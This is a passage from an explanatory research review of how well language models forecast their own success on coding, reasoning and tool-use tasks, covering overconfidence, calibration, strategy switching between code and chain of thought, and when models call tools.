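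The forecasts reflected differences between the models much less well. Adding the overestimates to the success rates gives average forecasts on TBLite of about 86% for GLM-5.2, 77% for Tmax-9B and 80% for Qwen3.5-9B. These forecasts span only nine points, although the success rates span 31. The extra training that produced Tmax-9B raised the success rate by 13 points but slightly lowered the average forecast.

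The wording of the question does not seem to be the main cause of overconfidence. *Blind Spots* neutrally asked for the probability of success, with no system prompt and no mention of costs. Barkan and colleagues' warning about mistakes should, if anything, have lowered the forecasts. In their contract experiment, the models stayed overconfident even after failing repeatedly. Kaddour and colleagues let the model study the project before it answered, but its forecasts still did not come close to the true rates. No experiment varied only the wording of the request for an advance forecast, so the exact effect of wording is unknown.

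All these experiments count an attempt as successful if it passes tests the model has not seen. If a test requires something the task description leaves out, a sound solution fails and the model looks overconfident. Such tests could explain part of the gap on any one benchmark, but they would have to be very common to explain gaps of 30 points or more.

### How much ranking ability is there?

The evidence that models can rank tasks before an attempt is weaker than the evidence that they are overconfident. In Kaddour and colleagues' results, the intervals for GPT and Claude reach down to 0.50 and 0.49, so the apparent ranking ability could be due to chance. Barkan and colleagues used more than ten times as many tasks, so their finding that most models rank tasks better than chance is firmer.

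A model can forecast well and still have a low AUROC. Suppose a model solves half of its tasks 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, and predicts these success rates exactly. If it attempts each task once, its AUROC will be about 0.80, because it will fail some of the easy tasks and solve some of the hard ones. The best possible AUROC in these experiments is unknown, but probably below 1.

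Even so, confidence scores for code can contain very little information about which attempts succeed. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) examines scores for programs that models have already written, partly on BigCodeBench. Correcting the overall level of the scores greatly reduced their Brier score, but they were still barely better than assigning every task the benchmark's average pass rate.

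Models' limited ability to rank problems by their chance of success may come mostly from recognizing hard problems, which requires no self-knowledge. When Barkan and colleagues compared the models they had tested by then, all of them had solved the same 271 of the 1,140 BigCodeBench tasks and failed the same 193. A forecaster that could recognize these two groups would do better than chance for any of the models. *Blind Spots* picks out two tasks as examples, and the forecasts reflected each model's own ability only on the second. On the first, which involved authentication over a web connection, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On the second, which involved registering a machine-learning model, GLM-5.2 forecast 96% and succeeded 29 times, while Qwen3.5-9B forecast 18% and succeeded once.

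Questions about a whole type of task may be even less useful. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, had four older models predict facts about people and things from rows of data, such as survey answers or medical records. They also described each task to the model and asked how well it would do, but these ratings were a comparatively unreliable guide to its performance. One difficulty is that knowing the subject matter does little to predict performance. For GPT-4o-mini, only 19% of the variation in performance was between datasets, and the rest was between tasks on the same dataset. The models' predictions for individual rows were more informative. In many tasks, the predictions with probabilities closest to 0 or 1 were the most accurate, even though the probabilities themselves were badly calibrated.

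### Newer models

Models released in 2026 still give high forecasts of success, with some ability to rank which attempts are more likely to succeed. This was true of ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra when it attempted open mathematical conjectures. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found similar optimism outside mathematics and programming. It tested eight models on 100 simulated household tasks, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, all with a high level of reasoning. The tasks ranged from simple actions, such as waving, to chores with several steps, such as mopping up a stain and then sitting down.

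Before starting, each model listed the task requirements it expected to meet and gave the probability that this list would be exactly right. The models generally expected almost complete success. Their expectations fell toward the actual results as they worked but were usually still too high at the end. The AUROC of the initial probabilities was between 0.72 and 0.87, well above the values that Kaddour and colleagues found.

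These numbers don't show that newer models are better at predicting their own success. A mixed set of tasks tends to produce a higher AUROC, because it is easier to rank a wave of the hand above a long chore than to rank one difficult software repair above another. The probabilities also refer to the list, not directly to success, so a model could score well by correctly predicting that it would meet only some of the requirements. Some of the overconfidence was hard to avoid, because the simulator was designed to disrupt about half of the attempts, for instance by making the model drop an object, and the task descriptions don't indicate when this will happen.

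All eight models judged the outcome more accurately after the work than they had forecast it beforehand, but the AUROC of their stated probabilities rose for five models and fell for three. The advantage of early forecasts, which use less information, in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment may therefore be specific to reviewing code, if it is real at all.

AI developers test new models far more widely than most academic researchers can, but two recent reports from Anthropic concentrate on kinds of overconfidence other than misjudging whether an attempt will succeed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a test called "Overconfidence", in which the model needs the exact command for an unfamiliar tool and scores well if it reads the documentation before running anything, instead of guessing. Opus 5 scored near the maximum. However, the same report mentions a surprising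 number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports how often the model declines to answer factual questions, an implicit measure of its confidence. Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. The rate of declining indicates how willing the model is to answer, but it doesn't give a probability to compare with a success rate.

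### Forecasts that leave out the strategy

Researchers also often don't tell the model how it will have to work when they ask for a forecast. Barkan and colleagues turned hidden reasoning off in their first experiment but didn't mention this in their question. A reasoning model may have been forecasting its success with reasoning on, which would make it look more overconfident than it was. This can't fully explain the overconfidence, because models without hidden reasoning were overconfident too. In the contract experiment, the model was told there would be no chain of thought, and the forecasts were still too high.

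*Blind Spots* has a similar gap. Its question mentions a command-line environment but not the harness, the software that passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results. In a separate comparison on TBLite, Qwen3.5-9B scored 43% with one harness and 25% with another. Its average forecast of about 80% would be 37 points too high for the first and 55 for the second. GLM-5.2 scored between 73% and 84% depending on the harness, so its average forecast of about 86% would be almost right for the best harness and 13 points too high for the worst.

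## Can a model tell whether code or step-by-step reasoning will solve a problem?

Stein and colleagues named both strategies, chain of thought and a program-writing procedure, when they asked models for ratings. They then ran both on every problem to see which worked. Their system uses the ratings to choose a strategy for each problem. With Gemini-2.0-Flash, it chose correctly about two-thirds of the time when the choice affected the result. That is clearly better than chance, but it is weaker evidence that the model's stated probabilities are calibrated.

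### How the switch works

The switch starts with a separate request to the model. The prompt calls the exercise hypothetical and forbids the model to answer the problem, write code or sketch any part of a solution. The model then gives ten probabilities between 0 and 1. Five of them mainly concern code on its own:

1. Simple code can express the full solution.
2. A first attempt at the code would run without debugging.
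3. A systematic method, such as trying every possibility, would reliably find the answer.
4. Code can represent all the intermediate variables and conditions.
5. Rules, formulas or data can capture the necessary background knowledge.

The other five compare code with chain of thought:

6. Code would be better at avoiding invented steps and unjustified assumptions.
7. The problem needs arithmetic or data handling that code would get right and words would probably get wrong.
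8. The problem has many special cases that code would handle and words might miss.
9. A fixed algorithm would be more reliable than intuitive reasoning.
10. Overall, code would produce a correct solution more reliably.

The prompt also tells the model to be cautious, to lower its probabilities whenever it is uncertain, and to assume that small mistakes can cause failure. This advice is meant to apply to both strategies, but a higher rating favors code on all ten items, so caution can only make code look worse. On a hard problem, a model that follows these instructions lowers all ten ratings, even if chain of thought is just as likely to fail. A model that can't tell which strategy is better should answer 50% to the tenth item, but the prompt pushes its answer lower.

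None of the items asks for the chance that chain of thought would succeed.

A logistic classifier combines the ratings p₁ to p₁₀ into one score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₀p₁₀

Stein and colleagues fitted the constant b and the ten weights separately for each model, using a random 20% of the problems in each benchmark, and tested the result on the other 80%. The fit can correct a model's biases. If a model consistently rates code too low, for example, a larger b raises all its scores. Stein and colleagues do not say which problems in the 20% they used for the fit, although only the discordant ones show which strategy was right.

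If the switch selects code, the model first extracts the relevant facts from the problem as structured data, then writes a program that takes these data as input. An interpreter runs the program, and a language model checks it for faults such as an answer typed directly into the code. The model can revise the program up to 30 times. The rating prompt mentions none of this, so the model rates "code" without being told that it will get many chances to fix its mistakes.

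### How often it chose correctly

The test used 30 benchmarks. Of these, 23 came from BIG-Bench Extra Hard and ranged from logic puzzles and arithmetic to sarcasm and film recommendations. The other seven were two sets of questions about images, one set about family relationships, and four sets of competition mathematics problems. Code suited some benchmarks far better than others. The classifier for "algorithmic" problems applied that label to no problems in five benchmarks and to at least 94% of problems in 14.

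Exactly one of the two strategies succeeded on 24.8% of the samples. On these discordant instances, Gemini-2.0-Flash's switch picked the successful strategy 65.3% of the time. Stein and colleagues don't report this figure for GPT-4.1-mini or o4-mini. The published accuracies imply about 4,660 test problems per model. If the 24.8% applies to Gemini, about 1,160 of those problems were discordant, which puts the margin of error on the 65.3% at about three percentage points.

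Of the 24.8% of problems that only one method solved, the switch solved 65.3%, which added 16.2 percentage points to overall accuracy. A coin flip would have added 12.4 points and a perfect chooser 24.8, so the switch was 3.8 points better than a coin flip and 8.6 points short of perfect. Some of those 8.6 points may be impossible for any forecaster to gain, because luck decides which method succeeds on some of these problems.

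If one strategy won most of the discordant instances, always choosing it would do much better than a coin flip, so a coin flip would be too easy a standard. The accuracies for individual benchmarks allow a rough check. Over all the test problems, Gemini solved about 30.3% with chain of thought alone and 33.5% with the switch, so always choosing chain of thought must have added about 3.3 points less than the switch did (calculated before rounding).

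| Way of choosing | Correct on discordant instances | Points of accuracy added |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | 100% | 24.8 |
| The switch | 65.3% | 16.2 |
| Always chain of thought | about 52% | about 12.9 |
| Coin flip | 50% | 12.4 |
| Always code | about 48% | about 11.9 |

The two strategies were almost evenly matched, so the coin flip is a fair comparison here. Neither fixed rule comes close to the switch.

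### Problems with the published averages

Stein and colleagues mostly report accuracy as a harmonic mean across benchmarks, as Kazemi and colleagues recommend. The harmonic mean gives most weight to the lowest values. The harmonic mean of 10% and 50% is about 17%, while the ordinary average is 30%.

The whole system raised Gemini's harmonic mean accuracy from 10.7% with chain of thought to 20.1%. The entire net gain came from three benchmarks, which involve scheduling, tracking the properties of objects and repairing damaged tables. Chain of thought solved less than 2% of each. Without the improvement on these three, the harmonic mean would have been about 10.5%. (These calculations add one percentage point to every accuracy, which reproduces the published averages.) Most of the programs for these benchmarks were non-trivial, so the switch must have sent most of their problems to code. The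 harmonic mean can therefore rise substantially even if the system has little skill at telling which problems within a benchmark are better suited to code.

An ablation, in which the researchers removed parts of the system one at a time, gives a more direct estimate of the switch's contribution:

| Version, with Gemini-2.0-Flash | Harmonic mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system | 20.8% |
| Without the switch, so always code | 18.3% |
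| Also without revising programs | 12.9% |
| Also without extracting data first | 4.3% |

The switch adds 2.5 points in this table but 2.2 in the paper's text, and extracting data first adds 8.6 points in the table but 4 in the text. It is also unclear which benchmarks the 20.8% covers. The table's caption limits it to BIG-Bench Extra Hard, but another table lists 17.1% for the full system on that benchmark, and the detailed results confirm the lower number. Across all 30 benchmarks, the system's accuracy was 20.1%.

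In their NeurIPS abstract, Stein and colleagues claim gains of up to 8.6 points over single programs and 9.4 over chain of thought. Both gains fit 20.1%, not 20.8%. The ablation probably came from a different run. It may still be a fair comparison of the four versions, but its numbers can't be combined with those in the other tables. For example, subtracting its 18.3% from the 17.1% would suggest that the switch did harm.

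Results on the 13 mostly non-algorithmic benchmarks are more consistent. Gemini's harmonic mean accuracy on them was 15.1% when it always wrote programs, 18.4% with the switch and 19.9% with chain of thought alone. The switch avoided most, but not all, of the accuracy lost by using code on unsuitable problems.

### Choosing between tasks or between problems

A switch can beat both fixed rules even if it chooses the same strategy for every problem in a benchmark, for example code for table repairs and step-by-step reasoning for sarcasm. Stein and colleagues don't compare their switch with a rule that picks, for each benchmark, the strategy that did better on the 20% of problems set aside for fitting. It is therefore unclear how much of the 65.3% comes from telling problems apart within a benchmark.

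Some of their results suggest that the switch often picks the same method for every problem in a benchmark. They also tested Qwen3-235B-A22B, a model with public weights, on the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Extra Hard. On 12 of them, its accuracy with the switch was identical to its accuracy with chain of thought, which is what would happen if the switch had chosen chain of thought for every problem. In other cases, the switch clearly chose different methods for different problems in a benchmark. On CLEVR, which asks about images of simple objects, at least 46% of Gemini's answers came from programs, and accuracy rose from 64% to 69%. But code might have done equally well on the rest of CLEVR. The two word-sorting problems show that the ratings can differ sensibly within a task, but these problems were chosen as illustrations.

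The switch also made some serious mistakes. On a benchmark about time arithmetic, GPT-4.1-mini was right 59% of the time with chain of thought. The switch sent at least 99% of the problems to code, and accuracy fell to 46%. When the model instead wrote one program per problem, without the extraction and revision steps, it was right 71% of the time. Whether code beat chain of thought therefore depended on the coding procedure, and a model that isn't told which procedure it will use can't give a forecast that is right for both.

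### What the calibration curve measures

Stein and colleagues plot the switch's score against the share of discordant instances that code solved. They call the switch well calibrated, with notable deviations at the extremes. They don't report an expected calibration error or the number of cases in each bin, so it is hard to judge how large or certain those deviations are.

If Gemini's scores were perfectly calibrated, at most 38% of them could be above 90% or below 10%. A calibrated score of 80% leads to the right choice 80% of the time, and so does a score of 20%, because the switch then chooses step-by-step reasoning. The switch's accuracy should therefore equal its average confidence in the strategy it picks, which for Gemini would be 65.3%, only 15.3 points above a coin flip. The share of extreme scores could reach 38% only if all the others were exactly 50%, so the true share is probably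 much lower.

The curve tests the fitted score, not the probabilities the model wrote. A logistic classifier with a constant term normally has an average prediction that matches the average outcome in the data used to fit it. The test problems came from the same 30 benchmarks, so good average calibration on them is unsurprising. The curve does show that a simple formula, fitted on past results, can turn a model's ratings into usable probabilities for similar problems. But the curve would look the same even if the ratings were far too high or too low, so a rating of "80%" on the tenth item doesn't necessarily mean that code will win 80% of such cases.

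A low ECE would not show much either, because a constant score of 50% would have an ECE of only about 0.02 on Gemini's discordant instances. The switch's 65.3% does show that its scores carry information.

The fitted weights might show which of the ten ratings carry that information, but the paper's text and table disagree about them. According to the text, items 5 and 6 mattered most for Gemini, items 8 and 5 for GPT-4.1-mini, and items 2 and 1 for o4-mini. Stein and colleagues conclude that o4-mini, the reasoning model, relied on how algorithmic a problem was, while the other two relied more on what code could do for them. But in the table, GPT-4.1-mini has a weight of 0.01 on item 8 and 0.40 on item 1, while o4-mini has 0.35 on item 8. The two models' labels seem to be swapped in either the text or the table. If the table is right, the conclusion about reasoning models does not hold.

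Gemini's weight on item 6 is −0.21, so a higher rating for the statement that code would avoid invented steps made the switch less likely to choose code. Negative weights like this are common when inputs overlap. Ratings of ten similar statements tend to rise and fall together, and the classifier can then give one a negative weight to offset the others. The tenth item, the direct comparison, has a positive weight for all three models but never the largest.

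### Using the ratings without fitting

Stein and colleagues also tried two versions of the switch that need less data. The zero-shot version uses the tenth rating alone, with no fitting. The leave-one-out version fits the classifier on 29 benchmarks and applies it to the remaining one, repeating this for each benchmark. The harmonic mean accuracies across all 30 benchmarks were:

| Model | Chain of thought only | One program per problem | Zero-shot switch | Leave-one-out switch | Fully fitted switch |
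|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 10.7% | 11.5% | 19.9% | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 21.1% | 29.7% | 25.9% | 30.2% | 30.5% |
| o4-mini | 30.4% | 34.0% | 38.9% | 39.3% | 39.7% |

The single rating did almost as well as the fully fitted classifier for Gemini and o4-mini. For GPT-4.1-mini, it scored 4.6 points lower, and the whole system then did worse than writing one simple program for every problem. This could be because GPT-4.1-mini rates code too low, which fitting would correct, but the paper doesn't test that explanation. The leave-one-out results are encouraging because they show that the fitted weights work on unfamiliar tasks. However, they measure only accuracy, and the score could be much less well calibrated on an unfamiliar task.

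Models' raw ratings helped much less in an earlier experiment. In *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2024) asked models to score, from 0 to 10, their confidence in solving the task with code and their confidence in solving it in words. The model then used the strategy with the higher score, or started with words if the scores were close. Unlike the ten items, these scores are separate estimates of each strategy's chance of success.

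They tested six models on up to 14 tasks, including multiplication, planning and logic puzzles. All the tasks have solutions in code, though the code is sometimes hard to write. They expressed each success rate as a percentage of the best method's rate on the same task, and averaged over tasks:

| Model | Always words | Always code | Model's own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.9 | 80.3 | 86.9 |
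| GPT-4o-mini | 75.9 | 77.4 | 76.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.3 | 68.1 | 59.2 |
| o1-preview | 81.9 | 93.3 | 75.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 72.0 | 74.7 | 69.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 68.0 | 69.2 | 49.0 |

Only GPT-4o clearly benefited from choosing between code and step-by-step reasoning. The other models would have done better by always writing code, and four of the six did worse than with either fixed strategy.

Bad choices can't fully explain these results. One task was to count a letter in a long word and list its positions. GPT-4o-mini succeeded 78% of the time when it reasoned in words and 100% of the time with code. Choosing words every time should have given 78%, but the model succeeded only 51% of the time when it made the choice itself. The longer prompt must have made it worse at solving the task by asking for the two scores, the choice, the solution and a reflection on the attempt all at once. Stein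 and colleagues' switch avoids this problem by collecting the ratings in a separate request, so its results are better evidence about the choice itself.

Chen and colleagues got better results when the model answered in both ways and then combined the two attempts into a final answer. The six models averaged 79.5 with this method, compared with 77.2 when they always wrote code and 69.4 when they chose for themselves. But the method used an average of about 3,680 tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), compared with 1,408 when the models chose and 683 when they always wrote code.

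### Tests on later models

The calibration plot covers models from early 2025 and still seems to be the only one of its kind. The software needed to repeat it on newer models is public in the code repository *PIPS* (adaminsky, 2025), which supports models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. By default, PIPS runs only the strategy the switch chooses, but a user can also run each strategy directly, which is necessary for finding discordant instances.

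In the closest later test, from *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026), models read two finished solutions to a machine-learning task and, without running either, predicted which would perform better. DeepSeek-V3.2 with its reasoning mode on was right 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%, compared with 50% for guessing and 50.8% for a simple rule based on the programs' complexity.

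These scores are a little lower than the 65.3% for Gemini's switch, even though the models were given both solutions. The two results aren't directly comparable, since two programs for the same task may differ less than code and step-by-step reasoning do. In the newer experiment, accuracy was 56.7% when the prompt contained only the task description and the code, 59.0% when it also included statistics about the data, and 61.3% with a written analysis of the data. An analysis of irrelevant data left accuracy at 56.8%, so the improvement came from the content and not from the longer prompt. The ten-item switch gives the model only the problem, so adding information about how similar problems turned out might also improve its ratings.

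Other recent work studies which strategies models choose, without asking them for a forecast. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) uses 1,024 attempts per problem to estimate how often a model can solve math problems without running Python, and compares this with how often it calls Python anyway. This gives a far better estimate of the success rate than the calibration plot, which uses a single run per strategy, but the study has no probabilities stated by the models to compare with that estimate.

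*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) examines how distilled models, which learn from a stronger model's outputs, choose between two ways of reasoning in words, either working straight through a problem or checking and revisiting earlier steps. Their choice depended more on irrelevant features of the wording than on the problem's structure, and small changes to the first few words of the answer could change it. A model's ratings of code and words might be similarly sensitive to wording. Stein and colleagues used one version of their rating prompt and did not test whether rephrasing a problem changes which method the switch selects.

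### Confidence in finished programs

Researchers can also compare code and step-by-step reasoning after a model has tried both, by checking which strategy's answers come with more trustworthy confidence. *Program-Aided Reasoners (Better) Know What They Know* (Kabra, Rangreji and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison by drawing ten answers to each problem with each strategy. It measured confidence as the share of answers that matched the most common one, rather than asking the models for probabilities. If seven of ten programs return 15, the confidence in 15 is 70%.

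The tests covered two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo, and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA 2, on five sets of problems in arithmetic, dates, counting and repeating words. For the OpenAI models, code had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than chain of thought in all ten comparisons. The published values averaged 0.07 for code and 0.18 for chain of thought. For the LLaMA models, code had a lower ECE in only five of ten comparisons, and both averages were about 0.11.

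Code was also usually more accurate, which could by itself reduce the calibration error. When text-davinci-003 counted objects with programs, it was right 98% of the time and its ten answers almost always agreed, leaving little room for calibration error. Kabra and colleagues adjusted for accuracy in a statistical model and still found that code lowered the OpenAI models' ECE by about 0.10, but they found no significant effect for LLaMA. The adjustment uses only 20 measurements per model family, and one of the five problem sets has just 32 problems.

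They suggest that code is better calibrated because programs vary less. A typical program sets up its variables, calculates and returns a result, so only the calculation leaves much room for differences. To test whether less variation helps, they lowered the sampling temperature of the larger LLaMA model, which makes its answers more alike. At the four lower temperatures, code was better calibrated than words in 18 of 20 comparisons. But too little variation made both strategies worse calibrated, because ten nearly identical attempts agree even when they are all wrong. At the lowest temperature, the ECE for words on a set of arithmetic problems with large numbers reached 0.42, while accuracy was only 24%.

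These results suggest that comparing how strongly each strategy's samples agree can be an unreliable way to choose between finished answers. On the counting problems, text-davinci-003 had an ECE of 0.29 with words and 0.02 with code. An agreement of 80% therefore indicated a different chance of being correct for each strategy, and these unequal errors don't cancel when the two are compared. This method also needs 20 attempts per problem.

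*Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) offers a clue to why code might give more consistent answers. On 40 algorithmic tasks, writing code and running it was 31.6 percentage points more accurate than reasoning in words. When the model wrote code but worked out the result without an interpreter, the advantage was only 0.15 points. On these tasks, nearly all the benefit came from the interpreter's reliable execution.

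A prediction of whether code will solve a problem should therefore depend mainly on whether the model can write a correct program. A prediction for step-by-step reasoning must also account for mistakes in carrying out each step. These mistakes could make the model's answers vary even when it understands the problem, which would fit the pattern Kabra and colleagues found, although Tong and colleagues did not measure confidence.

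Later research on confidence in code has largely turned to software development, where the program is the product. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* cites work from 2024 to 2026 on calibration, on estimating uncertainty and on when a model should defer instead of answering. This work can help a programmer decide whether to trust a particular program, but it doesn't compare the program with an answer reasoned out in words.

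## Do models turn to longer reasoning or tools where these help?

Most people never ask a language model to predict which strategy will work, so the only sign of its prediction is whether it answers at once, reasons at length or calls a tool. Several experiments have compared the results of these choices with the results of the alternatives. Some models chose clearly better than chance, while others did no better than chance. Even when a model correctly identified that it needed help, calling a tool could make it less accurate.

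### Confidence as a trigger for longer reasoning

Some recent models let the user turn chain of thought on or off. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, tested whether a model's confidence in a direct answer could be used to decide when it needs chain of thought. The model first answers without chain of thought, and a confidence measure scores that answer. If the score falls below a threshold, the model answers again with chain of thought. They tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 on about 10,000 questions from seven datasets covering common sense, general knowledge, science, logic and school math.

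They compared four confidence measures:

- **Stated confidence.** The model writes a probability between 0 and 1 after its answer.
- **P(True).** The model sees its answer again and has to say whether it is (A) true or (B) false. The score is the probability it gives to "A".
- **Perplexity.** This is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens in its answer. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the geometric mean is 0.63 and the perplexity is 1.58. A lower perplexity means higher confidence.
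- **Margin.** This is the gap between the model's two most likely answers. If it gives 60% to one option and 25% to the next, the margin is 0.35.

All four measure confidence in the direct answer after it has been given, and none estimates the chance that chain of thought will succeed. If both strategies would fail on a question, low confidence in the direct answer is correct, but the extra reasoning is wasted.

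Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared the measures with two other ways of choosing. Random gating sends a share r of the questions to chain of thought without looking at them, so its expected accuracy is a weighted average:

accuracy = (1 − r) × accuracy of direct answers + r × accuracy with chain of thought

A perfect chooser uses chain of thought exactly when the direct answer is wrong.

To imitate real use, the researchers set each threshold on 10% of the questions and tested it on the rest. They picked the threshold that used the fewest tokens while keeping accuracy within one percentage point of always using chain of thought. The table shows the measure that saved the most reasoning for each model, with the random-gating figures calculated from the formula:

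| | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always direct | 54.1% | 67.8% | 57.8% |
| Always chain of thought | 79.9% | 83.8% | 79.1% |
| Best measure | Margin | P(True) | P(True) |
| Questions sent to chain of thought | 68% | 74% | 91% |
| Accuracy with that measure | 79.1% | 82.8% | 78.4% |
| Random gating at the same rate | 71.7% | 79.6% | 77.1% |
| Perfect chooser | 85.0% | 87.9% | 83.8% |

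The two larger models could skip chain of thought on roughly 30% of the questions and lose about one point of accuracy. The share of tokens saved was smaller. GPT-OSS-20B skipped chain of thought on 32% of questions but saved only 65 of the 483 tokens that reasoning adds per question, or 13%. The questions it skipped were mostly ones that would have needed little reasoning.

Using confidence to decide when to reason saved effort but did not improve the choice of strategy. The published accuracies imply that, for GPT-OSS-20B, only one of the two strategies, direct answering or chain of thought, succeeded on 36% of the questions. Chain of thought corrected a wrong direct answer on 30.9% of all questions and spoiled a right one on 5.1%, so always using it picks the successful strategy on 86% of the questions where only one succeeded. The margin measure did so on about 84%, compared with 63%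 for random gating at the same rate. It prevented few of the spoiled answers, probably because the model tended to be unsure of these direct answers and so reasoned about them anyway.

### Why the measures worked in some settings only

No measure was best for every model. With GPT-OSS-20B, margin and perplexity beat random gating at every rate, while P(True) and stated confidence often did worse than random. With Qwen3-32B, P(True) worked best, and the margin and perplexity scores were too close together for a threshold to separate them well. With Qwen3-8B, no measure beat random gating at every rate. Gating on stated confidence sent about 99% or more of the questions to chain of thought for all three models, so it saved almost nothing. Anyone using this method would have to test the measures on their own model first.

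Lewis-Lim and colleagues suggest that larger models did better because they are better calibrated. However, their evidence is a higher AUROC, which measures discrimination, not calibration. With only three models from two families, the effect of size is hard to separate from other differences.

How much reasoning could be skipped also depended on the type of question. On school math problems, it was little, because direct answers were usually wrong. When asked how many guests would come to a party after some had canceled, the model answered 25 directly and reached the correct answer, 14, only by working through the steps. On three of the common-sense and general-knowledge datasets, the two larger models could match the accuracy of always reasoning with 30–50% fewer tokens. On graduate-level science questions, many direct answers were right, but the measures identified them poorly.

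Some of the advantage over random gating may come from telling datasets apart, as with Stein and colleagues' switch, but not all of it, because there are also savings within single datasets.

### Needing help and benefiting from it

In that experiment, the researchers used a threshold to decide when the model should reason. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied models that decide for themselves whether to call a tool. They ran each problem without the tool, with a compulsory call, and with the decision left to the model. Comparing the first two results shows whether the model should have called the tool in the third.

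They divide the decision into three parts, using scores from 0 to 1:

- **Need:** the model's score without the tool is below an acceptable level.
- **Utility:** the score with the tool minus the score without it.
- **Affordability:** whether the gain justifies the cost of the call. If only K calls are allowed, the best policy spends them on the K problems with the largest gains.

A score can't exceed 1, so utility is at most 1 minus the score without the tool. A model that already gets a problem completely right can't benefit from a call. Failing without the tool doesn't guarantee a benefit, since the model may also fail with it.

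In the main test of web search, the task was to write a paragraph about each of 500 topics from real chat logs, such as "National Guards" or the product code "CDA01". GPT-4o split each paragraph into separate claims and checked them online, and the score was the share of claims that were correct. Scores were grouped into three bands (roughly 0–0.1, 0.1–0.9 and 0.9–1). Without search, GPT-OSS-120B scored below the acceptable level of about 0.9 on 350 topics. Search moved only 154 of these, or 44%, into a higher band, though some of the others improved within their band. Of the 150 topics on which the model already did well, search moved 48 into a lower band.

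Search lowered the model's score on some topics, including "Sky Blue". Without search, the model described the color and scored 1. With search, the results were about two soccer clubs associated with the name, Coventry City and Sky Blue FC, so the model wrote about those instead and scored 0.58.

The calculator tests show even more clearly that a model can need a tool without benefiting from it. In one test, models had to square numbers of 4 to 40 digits. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, got all 1,000 problems wrong without a calculator. It also got them all wrong with one, because it failed to use the calculator properly or to carry the result into its answer. When Wu and colleagues let the model decide whether to use the calculator, it called it every time.

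### When models decide for themselves

The formula for random gating also gives a standard for judging models' own decisions. If a model's calls are no better than random, its score should be about the average of its scores with and without the tool, weighted by how often it calls. The table applies this to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and to two open models with contrasting habits, GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemma 3 27B:

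| Task and tool | Model | No tool | Always tool | Own decision | Call rate | Random calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics, search | GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 32% | 0.85 |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 30% | 0.66 |
| | Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 92% | 0.78 |
| User questions, search | GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 32% | 0.86 |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 38% | 0.50 |
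| | Gemma 3 27B | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 58% | 0.59 |
| Word problems, calculator | GPT-5.5 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 29% | 0.73 |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 31% | 0.65 |
| | Gemma 3 27B | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 94% | 0.55 |

GPT-OSS-120B chose well when the tool was web search. On the user questions, searching every time lowered its score, but deciding for itself when to search gave a better score than always or never searching. On the topics, it searched too rarely and would have scored higher by always searching. Gemma searched for almost every topic, so letting it decide could make little difference. On the word problems, which are school math problems with very large numbers, no model's tool calls were noticeably better than random.

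GPT-5.5 had little to gain from search on average because it already did well without it. Wu and colleagues calculate that perfect decisions about whether to search would have raised its score on the topics from 0.85 to 0.94, which they describe as an upper bound. Part of that gain is luck, because the calculation takes the better of two single attempts and GPT-5.5 ran at temperature 1, where its answers vary from run to run.

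Compulsory search could also make GPT-5.5 less accurate. On 314 short factual questions, its accuracy fell from 65% to 57%. Perfect decisions about when to search would have given 76%, so search must have corrected its answers to about 11% of the questions and spoiled them on about 19%. When the model chose for itself, it searched on 49% of the questions and got 66% right, compared with 61% when searches were assigned at random. The experiment limited each output to 512 tokens, which may have left too little room to use the search results.

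Llama 3.2 3B made the most damaging calculator calls. On the word problems, the calculator corrected 10 of its answers but turned 219 right answers wrong, cutting its accuracy from 18% to 2%. When the model could choose whether to use the calculator, it did so on 97% of the problems, and its accuracy was again 2%. On products of two to seven smaller numbers, the calculator corrected no answers and turned 166 right answers wrong, but the model called it every time.

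Mistral Small 3.1, a model with 24 billion parameters, called the calculator much less often on the word problems, but its calls on the large multiplications were no better matched to where the calculator would help. The calculator would have corrected its answers to 656 of the 1,000 multiplications. The model called it on 351 of those 656 problems (54%) and on 204 of the other 344 (59%).

### Limited budgets

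Wu and colleagues also gave models a budget of $10,000 and a price for each search. Most models searched less as the price rose, but they often overspent, even when the prompt stated how many calls they had left. When they had to work out the number themselves, none kept to the budget.
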